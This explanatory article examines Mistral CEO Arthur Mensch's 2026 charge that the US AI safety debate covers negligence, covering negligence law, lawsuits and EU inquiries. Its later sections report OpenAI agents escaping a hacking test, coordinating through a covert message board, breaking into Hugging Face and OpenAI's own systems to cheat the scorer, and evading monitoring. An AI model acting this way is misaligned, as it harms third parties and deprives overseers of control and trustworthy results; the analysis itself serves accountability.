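# Arthur Mensch's charge that the US AI safety debate covers for negligence

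## What Mensch said and to whom

Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French artificial intelligence company Mistral, was interviewed by Annette Weisbach of the business news channel CNBC on Tuesday 29 September 2026. He said the debate over AI safety in the United States "has been a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". International Business Times' *Mistral CEO Takes Aim at OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quoted the sentence that evening. Constantin (2026), in *'A cover for the negligence'*, reported the interview the next morning for The Next Web, a technology news site, with the same quotation.

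AI safety is the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. By that September, the American debate about it covered dangers ranging from break-ins by AI software to the possible extinction of humanity, and the heads of the companies that build the most capable systems were among those giving warnings. Mensch was accusing some of his rivals of carelessness and saying that the warnings helped to hide it.

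### Companies and terms

Mensch entered the French engineering school École Polytechnique in 2011 and later co-founded Mistral, according to the school's *Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral, acting as a big brother* (2026). The company trains its own AI models and builds custom tools for individual businesses. It also presents itself as a European answer to American technology. In the foreword to Mistral AI's paper on Europe, Mensch wrote that the continent's citizens, businesses and governments had become "increasingly reliant on foreign dominance".

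Mensch's two best-known American rivals are OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, led by Dario Amodei, makes the Claude models. Both companies develop frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest level of capability at the time, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public in the autumn of 2026.

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on computers they control and sell access to the models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download and run the model. In July 2026 Mensch used this difference as a sales argument, urging businesses to choose open models because, he said, providers of closed models keep their customers' data and compete with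 them. Stan (2026) observed in *Mistral CEO* that this pitch favored Mistral itself. The difference also matters for safety. A company that runs a model on its own computers can record what the model does and switch it off. Once the weights are public, monitoring a copy and switching it off are up to whoever runs it.

Most of the trouble in 2026 came from agents. An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a browser or a command line, to take actions over many steps. A person sets the task but usually does not choose the steps. The model writes a command, the software around it runs the command and returns the result, and the model uses that result to write its next command. This continues until the task is finished or someone stops it.

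Developers test agents in closed computer systems called test environments, from which a model should not be able to reach anything real. If there is a gap in the isolation, such as an internet connection left open by mistake, an agent can break into someone else's computers during a test.

### The interview

After making the accusation, Mensch turned to agents. He said that agents given a lot of tools become "very dynamic" and "can go and do things that you do not expect". A case made public five days earlier fits this description. OpenAI's researchers had given an agent an ordinary desk research task, looking into public spending on medicines, and it was working on the open internet, outside any test environment. According to Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, the agent tried different techniques to get the information and ended up entering the Medicare Statistics Portal, a government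 site with data on the country's health service, without authorisation. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported that investigators had so far found no evidence of access to personal information.

Mensch went on to say that companies need systems that can contain agents. Containment means technical limits on what an agent can reach or change, such as which websites it may open, which files it may write to, and which passwords it holds. He added that Mistral gives the businesses it works with monitoring systems for their agents. Monitoring means recording and checking an agent's actions so that someone can stop a harmful one or trace it afterwards. Good containment would have kept the agent out of the Australian portal whatever it tried. With good monitoring, OpenAI would have learned of the intrusion when it happened in June, rather than in August, when OpenAI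 said it found out.

Mensch's example of good practice, though, is the monitoring of agents that Mistral provides after a sale to customers such as banks and manufacturers. Several of the incidents that made news in 2026 happened earlier, during the developers' own tests and research. They include three cases that Anthropic described in July, in which Claude models reached the internet during a test and got into an organisation's real systems. To compare Mistral fairly with other developers on these incidents, we would need to know how it tests its own models, and we can learn little about that from a monitoring product for clients.

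Mensch then called the American laboratories' lead in the race "not extremely large" and said he expected Mistral's next generation of models to close the gap "very significantly". Neither phrase includes a figure. He had reasons to sound confident, since Mistral had been raising capital for the computing power to train what he called "bigger and more powerful models". Earlier in the month, Dotan, Weber and colleagues (2026) had noted in *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* that the company was bringing in billions while still struggling with an "identity crisis".

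Finally, Amodei had urged AI developers that month to slow the pace at which they improve their models, and Mistral had no plans to do so. This wording is CNBC's, as Constantin relays it, and not a quotation from Mensch. It agrees with the summary in a French report, *Arthur Mensch, PDG de Mistral AI, accuse les grandes entreprises mondiales*, which says that his answer is not to slow the development of ever more capable models. It also fits his warning near the end of October that Europe would be left with "leftovers" if it gave up on frontier AI, reported in *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

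Together, these points suggest an argument. Agents behave unpredictably, but engineers can deal with that by containing and monitoring them, so the companies in trouble should have done that engineering and nobody needs to slow down. The last step assumes that containment can keep up as the models improve, which Mensch does not defend in his reported remarks. A more capable agent may also be better at finding flaws in its containment. If so, a slower pace gives engineers time to fix them, and one can consistently want both containment and a slower pace. Someone who thinks containment is solved, or soon will be, has much less reason to wait.

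### The weeks before the interview

Mensch spoke at the end of an eventful month. The Next Web dates the Australian intrusion to September, when the public heard of it, but it happened in June. The Australian and United Nations dates in this list come from Coker.

- **4 September:** Reuters reports that OpenAI's agents hacked a page on a German wiki and used it as a message board, an incident OpenAI knew of and had not reported, as Forlini (2026), in *A string of controversies hits OpenAI, Anthropic*, recounts.
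- **9 September:** Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, report the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic.
- **10 September:** OpenAI tells the Australian government about the June intrusion, in an email to a general mailbox.
- **15 September:** The chiefs of OpenAI and Anthropic are by now calling for a slowdown, and President Trump and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia have dismissed their fears, according to Martindale (2026), in *AI leaders clash over safety fears*.
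- **15 September:** Mistral accuses some companies in the sector of using the moment to strengthen their market position, according to Boursorama's *Appels à réguler l'IA* (2026).
- **21 September:** Australia and 21 other countries call for global oversight of AI development.
- **23 September:** Altman asks the United Nations Security Council for strong global standards on AI safeguards.
- **24 September:** Albanese makes the Medicare intrusion public and calls it "unacceptable".
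- **28 September:** OpenAI confirms that it will not release its new model GPT-6.1 Astra, which fell short of its safety standards in internal tests, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026).
- **29 September:** Mensch speaks to CNBC, on the day of OpenAI's annual conference for developers.

### The unnamed competitors

In the sentence that made the headlines, Mensch referred to "some of our competitors" without naming them. International Business Times added the names OpenAI and Anthropic in its headline, and the French report's headline referred even more broadly to the big global companies that specialise in AI.

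OpenAI and Anthropic are nonetheless the most likely targets. Both had disclosed intrusions by their models and called for a slowdown. Mensch had also attacked the "marketing of fear" of his American competitors in June 2026. *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026), from franceinfo, presented that attack as directed at these two companies, whose wish for regulation Mensch attributed to a desire to stop others from catching up. Still, the current accusation is hard to answer because it refers only to "some" competitors and cites no incident. It is also easy to apply too broadly, because the two companies had different failures and handled them differently. Proof of carelessness at OpenAI would not strengthen the case against Anthropic.

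Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have replied to Mensch in public. The closest thing to a reply came two days before his remarks, in a 27 September Associated Press article about what the two companies stood to gain from their warnings, carried by ABC News as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson told the AP that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. Liz Bourgeois, speaking for OpenAI, pointed to the company's recent pause in training its most advanced models and said that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves".

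Anthropic's answer somewhat weakens the claim that the safety debate is a cover. If the company's calls for regulation are years old, they cannot have begun as a distraction from break-ins in 2026, although an old position can later become a convenient distraction. Neither answer addresses negligence, which the Associated Press had not asked about.

### Two claims in one sentence

Mensch's sentence combines the claim that some developers were negligent with the claim that the safety debate served to cover this up. The two claims need different evidence.

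Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. To show that a developer was negligent in a particular incident, one has to establish that it could have foreseen this kind of harm, that it left out a precaution a careful developer would have taken at the time, and that the omission caused the harm. An intrusion alone does not show negligence, since careful developers can also have accidents.

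Mensch's general remark that agents do things "you do not expect" supports his charge of negligence only if developers already knew that agents were unpredictable. Otherwise it could serve as a defence, since it is hard to blame a company for what nobody expected. A developer who cannot predict which website an agent will break into may still know that agents with many tools do surprising things, and that knowledge is a reason to limit what the agent can reach before it starts. The dates on which developers learned of earlier incidents are therefore important evidence.

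Mensch's claim that the safety debate is a cover has a stronger and a weaker reading. On the stronger reading, companies warn of future catastrophe in order to draw attention away from what their agents have already done. Proving that motive would take evidence such as internal messages, testimony from staff, or a steady pattern of warnings issued soon after embarrassments. On the weaker reading, talk of catastrophe may draw attention away from present failures even if the companies are sincere. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a similar point to the Associated Press, saying that Silicon Valley is more comfortable with a conversation about unproven threats than one about uncontrolled hacking, surveillance or the use of AI in war.

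Some facts count against even the weaker reading. The Medicare intrusion became public when the debate was at its loudest, yet it still drew considerable scrutiny. Albanese responded with an urgent review and asked for advice on whether to refer the matter to the police. OpenAI's silence about the German wiki is a better example of something hidden, but the company hid it by not reporting it and didn't need the debate to do so.

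Mensch's wording is also too broad. "The debate that we've seen in the U.S." includes people with no agents of their own and nothing to conceal, such as Coxon. Forlini quotes him as writing that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "this is not a marketing stunt". In the same post he said of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither is acting responsibly". His testimony supports the charge of carelessness but counts against the stronger reading, that the debate is a deliberate cover. People can be frightened of a technology and still handle it badly. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, makes nearly the opposite complaint. He told technology companies to stop pretending that their wish to slow down was "purely altruistic", which questions their motives and leaves open whether they were careless.

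Mensch's claim that the debate is a cover depends on his claim of negligence, but a company could be negligent even if there were no debate. The first question is therefore whether any of the intrusions amounted to negligence, which depends on what a careful developer would have done.

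## When a failure counts as negligence

Mensch used "negligence" in its everyday sense and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. But courts in common-law countries such as the United States, Britain and Australia have a test for negligence that is useful even when nobody sues, because it separates carelessness from bad luck.

### Duty, breach, causation and damage

To win a negligence case, a claimant has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused damage.

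The duty is to take reasonable care towards people whom one's conduct could foreseeably hurt. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the leading British case, Lord Atkin called these people one's neighbours, those so directly affected that one ought to think of them when acting. A company that gives a model hacking tools for a test can foresee that, if the model got out, it could harm the owners of other computers on the internet. But courts have had few chances to apply the old cases to AI agents. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic itself had warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

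Breach means taking less care than a reasonable person would have taken in the same position. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, sums up the American cases in its Restatement (Third) of Torts. The Restatement lists the main factors as the foreseeable likelihood and severity of harm, and the burden of the precautions that would have reduced the risk.

To prove causation, the claimant has to show that the harm would not have happened without the breach, and that it was the kind of harm whose risk made the conduct careless. A developer might reply that the agent, not the company, chose to break in. But a 2025 California law prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own, as Lotz noted in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026). A developer can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

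Damage may be the hardest part to prove after an AI break-in. If an agent enters a company's servers and leaves them intact, the company has mostly lost money on investigators and staff time, and American courts are reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses. So a developer can be careless and owe nothing. Mensch's charge is about the carelessness, which is a matter of breach. The best-known test for breach is the Hand formula, which comes from a case about a barge.

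### The Hand formula

In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The bargee, whose job was to look after it, had gone ashore the day before. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone aboard. He reasoned that this depended on the probability P that the barge would break away, the size L of the resulting loss, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Omitting a precaution is negligent if

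B < P × L

Hand concluded that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours because the harbour was so crowded with wartime traffic.

In a hypothetical case, a developer wants to test a model's hacking ability. Isolating the test completely would cost $2 million, and a break-out could cause a loss of $100 million. Omitting the isolation is negligent if the expected loss is more than $2 million, which means a break-out probability above 2%. At 5%, for example, the expected loss is $5 million, but at 1% it is only $1 million and the omission is not negligent.

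The answer depends a good deal on how many tests are counted and which precaution is considered. The 1% is for a single test. If the same isolated set-up would serve ten such tests, the chance of at least one break-out is nearly 10%, and $2 million looks cheap. Now suppose that, for a single test, the developer could pay $200,000 to have staff watch it and stop half of all break-outs before they do harm. That would prevent $500,000 of harm on average, so the developer would be negligent not to have the test watched, even though it would not be negligent to run the test without isolation.

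Courts rarely put numbers into the formula, and juries mostly hear about reasonable care instead. The formula is useful mainly for showing which facts to look for.

Hand also refused to let an industry set its own standard. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), he found tug owners at fault for having no working radios, on which their crews would have heard a storm warning, although radios were not yet standard on tugs. AI developers may face the same difficulty, because a developer does not clear itself by showing that its rivals took the same precautions. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and other groups have told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or restrain the models through prompts.

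### Why the numbers are hard to find

A developer testing a new model has no record comparable to harbour owners' long experience of barges breaking loose, and the record of older models probably understates the risk because the new model is more capable. Developers also run some tests without the safeguards they build into released products, partly because those safeguards would hide what the model can do. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, treats this as an aggravating fact, alleging that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes protections while experimenting with models it knows to be unpredictable.

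The loss is even harder to estimate, because it depends on whose computer the agent reaches. If an agent gets into a statistics website, the owner may lose a few days' work, but an agent that disabled a hospital's network could kill people. The companies themselves describe still larger catastrophes. Anthropic wrote in a filing for its share sale that the harm from a catastrophic incident might exceed what the entire insurance industry could underwrite, a passage that appears in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Insurers price P × L for a living, so if they can't do it here, a court will struggle too.

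The formula is also hard to apply when the possible loss is very large. A one-in-100,000 chance of losing $1 trillion is an expected loss of $10 million, five times the cost of isolation in the example above. If the chance is one in ten million, the expected loss is only $100,000, and isolation costs more than it saves. Nobody can measure the difference between those two probabilities for a model that has just finished training.

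A first incident makes P easier to estimate, and usually raises it. In the invented example, suppose the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its test environment has a gap. Agents would get out in one test out of five if there is a gap, and in one out of 200 if there isn't. The overall probability of a break-out is about 1.5%, just below the 2% line, so the developer may go ahead without the extra isolation. Then an agent gets out. The developer should now think it more likely than not that there is a gap. If nobody repairs anything, the probability of a break-out in the next test is about 14%, so running the same test again would clearly be negligent.

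This is why the order of events matters in the real cases. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a library of shared code. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Whether the May incident was a sufficient warning depends on what OpenAI knew about it by July. Public incidents also put rival companies on notice, so a developer that keeps quiet about an escape deprives them of that warning.

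### The lawsuits of autumn 2026

Three lawsuits over loss of control (agents acting beyond their developer's control) reached the San Francisco Superior Court between late September and mid-November. A separate antitrust suit concerns the proposed slowdown.

On 29 September, the day Mensch spoke to CNBC, the public interest law group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. According to Lotz, LASST argues that employees or officers caused the unauthorised access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". It objects in particular to OpenAI's decision to disable the agents' cyber guardrails and set them tasks they could not solve as intended. It wants an injunction forbidding such conduct. OpenAI called the suit completely without merit, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

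On 12 November four nonprofits, among them the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, is one of their lawyers. Their complaint covers much more than any one incident. The nonprofits contend that the companies have no reliable method of controlling their systems and no realistic plan for preventing further harm. They too ask for an injunction.

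California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued two OpenAI entities on 16 November, also over Hugging Face. He alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored warning signs, misled the public about its safety practices and obstructed his investigation. By his account, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Bonta is asking the court to end the alleged practices, make the defendants surrender any profits from them, and impose a penalty of $2,500 on each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted each misleading message as a separate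 violation, which could make the total far larger.

All three cases rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and none is an ordinary negligence case. The state also claims public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a whole community shares. These claims avoid some of the difficulties of suing for negligence. LASST, for instance, was not the victim of the break-in. It says that responding to the incident diverted its work and resources, which may be enough for an unfair-competition claim but would be a weak basis for negligence damages.

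Even so, the state's complaint comes close to arguing negligence. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. If the state can prove this, it will have shown foreseeability and a missing precaution. All three cases are at an early stage, and no court has decided whether these allegations are true.

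The complaints also bear on Mensch's claim that the safety debate covers for negligence. The nonprofits quote years of warnings by the companies' leaders, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Bonta points out that OpenAI has been warning of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. In court, such warnings help prove that the companies could foresee the harm. A company defending itself against a negligence claim would do better to say that nobody foresaw the danger.

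On 28 September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands on 14 October for documents about safety incidents.

### Strict liability

Because breach is so hard to prove, some people would drop it from the test. Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes whether or not it took care. In many places, for example, the owner of a tiger is liable for anyone the animal hurts, even if the owner took precautions. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, used this example in October to explain strict liability, which was winning support after the summer's incidents.

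One argument for strict liability is that the victim of an escaped agent needs to prove only that the developer's agent did the damage. The victim can't see the developer's logs, test designs or internal warnings, and even a state may struggle to get them. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted letters.

Another argument for strict liability is that it gives the developer a reason to ask whether a test is worth running at all. In the invented test with a 1% chance of a break-out, the developer saves money by omitting the isolation under either rule, because isolation costs $2 million and the expected loss is $1 million. The victims then bear any loss under negligence, whereas the developer bears it under strict liability. Strict liability also makes the developer estimate P and L, which a court would find difficult, and pay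 if the estimates are too low.

American courts apply strict liability to some activities, such as blasting with explosives, that remain highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. Whether testing AI agents belongs with them depends on whether developers can reliably control the agents, and Mensch and the four nonprofits disagree about that. Mensch talks as though companies can contain agents with the right systems. If he is right, a break-out usually points to a missing precaution, and negligence law can deal with it. If the nonprofits are right that no reliable method of control exists, a developer could take every known precaution and still lose control. Victims would then get no compensation under negligence law unless a court held that running the test was itself careless.

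Kahn also warned that strict liability might not work. A company can't pay more than its assets and insurance cover, so the threat of damages stops growing once the possible harm exceeds that amount. This makes the deterrent weakest for the worst disasters. He added that the rule might push AI companies into their customers' markets. A developer that has to pay for harm done through a customer's product may well prefer to offer the product directly and keep control of the model.

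The effect on open-weight models, which Kahn said the rule could curtail, might be larger. A company that sells access to its model can add the expected cost of accidents to its prices, but one that has published the weights can't control the copies and may earn nothing from them. If the law made it pay for any harm those copies caused, it might stop publishing weights. Lawmakers could avoid this by making whoever runs the agent liable, but then a developer could release a dangerous model and leave others to pay for the harm. Mistral has a stake in the choice because a negligence rule would make it liable only if it had been careless in releasing a model, which is a much easier standard to meet.

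### The European Commission's questions

A European regulator is looking into some of the same incidents. The EU AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires companies that build the most powerful models to identify and limit the dangers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Unlike a claimant in a negligence case, the Commission does not have to show that anyone suffered a loss.

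The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. On security, the office asks whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, as Constantin reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the inquiries to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office had judged that the documents the two companies handed over voluntarily were insufficient, and it wanted to know more about the Hugging Face break-in and the three organisations whose systems Claude models had entered.

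Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relayed a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The companies have a serious legal argument that the EU AI Act does not apply to tests. Its preamble excludes "product-oriented research, testing and development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the law "very clearly" does not cover development and testing, and that it was a stretch to treat an escape from a test as putting an agent into service.

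A Commission official, speaking anonymously, answered that the office would not enforce the law during testing, but could do so once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission has also told Soares that developers' duties last for a model's whole life, starting with its large pre-training run. Andrš (2026) likewise argued in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the law may apply to models that a company never releases.

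The text partly supports each side. The article that contains the exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions" from it, and an agent loose on the internet is in the real world. But the law defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and nobody planned the break-ins. Scannell's reading fits the wording better, while the official's avoids the odd result that a developer escapes the law because its failure came early. Neither reading settles whether the developers were careless, since a company can be exempt from the AI Act and still have run a reckless test.

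Herbosch (2026) argued in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, but according to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that the company failed to submit a required report on the RubyGems incident in May. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the EU's code of practice for AI developers, which commits them to reassess risks after serious incidents and to report cyber incidents. Those commitments are a fair measure of reasonable care, since the companies made them before the summer's break-ins became public.

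### Four questions for each incident

The legal test and the inquiries suggest four questions to ask about any of the incidents.

1. What was foreseeable? Earlier escapes count here, at the same company or elsewhere, and so do the developer's own warnings, provided that they came before the incident.
2. What precautions were in place? It matters what the missing ones would have cost. A forgotten internet connection is harder to excuse than a flaw that no engineer had seen before.
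3. Who detected the failure? If the victim had to tell the developer, then monitoring was absent or did not work, whatever one thinks of the containment.
4. How soon did the developer disclose it? Late disclosure cannot have caused the original break-in, but it can make the harm worse and leave other developers unwarned. It is also the most direct evidence on whether a company was hiding something.

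## Models that left their tests and entered real systems

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face while taking a test. Nine days later Anthropic announced that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations, also during tests. Both companies later published long accounts of what had gone wrong, and most of what outsiders know about their precautions comes from those accounts. The companies had reasons to leave things out, since regulators and members of Congress were already asking questions. The accounts are more reliable where they admit mistakes, because a company gains little by making them up.

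### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, which a developer needs to know before choosing safeguards for a release. It used ExploitGym, a test made up of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to exploit a weakness in software and retrieve hidden text called a flag. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which it now sells, and a research model that it never meant to release and that did most of the damage.

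To measure its models accurately, OpenAI turned off the filters that stop customers from using them to hack, and relied on isolation instead. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a closed test environment with no direct internet connection, but it could reach a shared internal service to install software.

Some of the tasks may have no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), there were 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. On average, agents discussed an unsolved task about 47 times as often as one that some model had solved. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and it let some agents reason for far longer than its customers' agents can. When agents could not solve a task honestly, they kept looking for another way.

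The agents were supposed to work separately, but they turned the shared service into a message board by leaving notes for one another there. At OpenAI's request, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. They counted about 1,200 agents on the board, of which 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face (Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

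Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of the servers behind Hugging Face's live service and took full control of at least one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code.

The agents did all this to cheat. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) described them as trying to steal the test's solutions. METR and Redwood found that within four hours the agents already had a trick for producing the flags. Judging by their written reasoning, the agents worried that the automatic scorer would reject a flag obtained by cheating, and their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how to fool it. OpenAI later explained that its version of the scorer never checked how an agent had found the flag, so the break-in did not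 improve the agents' scores.

Hugging Face was one of several outside targets. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, said an OpenAI agent had accessed its systems too. OpenAI later said that the agent had taken over only an application run by one of Modal's customers, and that Modal had confirmed its own platform was not breached. OpenAI also said that agents had entered four accounts on four other services during the incident, and that in two of them the agents had only read what was there.

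The agents also attacked OpenAI. By 19 July they had administrator access to part of its research systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool.

### What Hugging Face found

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before its staff knew whose agents had carried out the intrusion. The company's monitoring, which uses AI to sort real threats from background noise, had detected the intrusion. Staff then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which they ran on their own computers.

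Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It found no sign that anyone had tampered with the models and datasets its users share, but it was still checking whether the intruders had reached customers' or partners' data. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, hired outside investigators and reported the matter to law enforcement. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also made some private test data public for a time by copying it into a dataset that anyone could open.

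Neither company has put a figure on the loss. Hugging Face describes several days of urgent work by its staff and outside specialists, and the exposure of some confidential material. This damage is real but small compared with what the same access could have allowed. An attacker who wanted to do harm could have tried to tamper with software that a great many developers download.

### The warnings before July

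In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI traced the agents' behaviour back to the spring.

| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet during training and left notes for one another | An internal team saw an agent doing both |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the shared software service during an ExploitGym run | A monitoring tool raised an alert; staff traced it to the test and advised that the run need not stop |
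| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it crashed | Security staff rebuilt the service, closed the holes they knew of and told its maker; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again, set up a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | Its monitoring did not alert the researchers running the test |
| 17–21 July | Gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data was safe (17 July); investigated a new alert (19 July); found the link (20 July); went public (21 July) |

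The June alert is especially awkward for OpenAI. The staff who answered it worked out that agents were using the shared service as a message board and to move around the network. Two groups of employees had seen the behaviour by the time of the crash a week later, yet OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the crash and decided when testing could resume did not know about the message board or understand its significance. This explains the mistake but doesn't excuse it, because courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work.

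On 26 May, before the July intrusion, agents doing unrelated work had also used other people's Hugging Face accounts to create their own pages. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting the two incidents. It does not say whether anyone noticed the first one at the time, and a warning to Hugging Face in May would have been valuable.

### The case against OpenAI

By 7 July OpenAI had plenty of reason to expect another escape. Agents had reached the internet without permission, taken over an internal service and crashed it. The repairs closed particular holes, but OpenAI then gave the same tasks to the research model, which had trained while the first message board and the route to the internet were available. Within a day or so, its agents again had a message board and internet access.

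In the earlier invented example of the Hand formula, one escape raised the chance of another to about 14% if nobody repaired anything. If repairs removed three quarters of that risk, the remaining 3.5% would still be above the 2% at which a $2 million precaution was worth paying for. Nobody knows the true figures for OpenAI, but the example shows why a quick repair may not be enough after an escape.

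As a precaution, OpenAI could have kept ExploitGym switched off until somebody had established what the agents had been doing since May. It did switch the test off after the break-in, so the company could evidently manage without it for a while.

Another was to monitor the agents' chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. OpenAI already used automated monitors to check this text in many of its training runs and in most of its employees' coding work with agents, but it did not use them on this test. The need to measure hacking ability accurately doesn't explain the omission, because a monitor, unlike a filter, doesn't have to interfere until something goes wrong.

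OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This may overstate the monitors' ability, since the company has worked on them since then with this incident in mind, and it leaves open how the July version would have performed. But some of the agents' reasoning was so blunt that a fairly crude monitor might have caught it. One agent wrote that the group was attacking an outside company with a leaked credential and that this was "arguably unauthorized".

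Detection was no better. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stressed that OpenAI did not know about the break-in until a week later. OpenAI's first announcement said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but the alert of 19 July was about an attack on OpenAI's own systems, and at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face, which had published its disclosure three days earlier. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems, that alert might never have come.

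### OpenAI's reply

The strongest point in OpenAI's favour is that the behaviour was new. The company calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking others without authorisation. OpenAI had also tested the sandbox, and the agents got past it by combining previously unreported flaws. One of the outside investigators, who works on such risks professionally, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack had come as a surprise.

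This reply carries only limited weight in negligence law, because a defendant usually has to foresee only the kind of harm, not the exact way it happens. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords held the workmen's employer responsible, although nobody could have expected an explosion, because a child might well have burned himself on the lamps. By the same reasoning, OpenAI had to foresee only that agents built to hack, and already seen on the internet without permission, might hack somebody, not that hundreds of them would cooperate through a message board.

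OpenAI can also point out that it told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection and told the public the next day. It deserves credit for this prompt disclosure, though perhaps less than a company that volunteers something nobody else could have discovered. When the two companies compared notes on 20 July, Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI also did not disclose the May and June escapes until its staff described them at a security conference in August, although other developers could have used the information in June.

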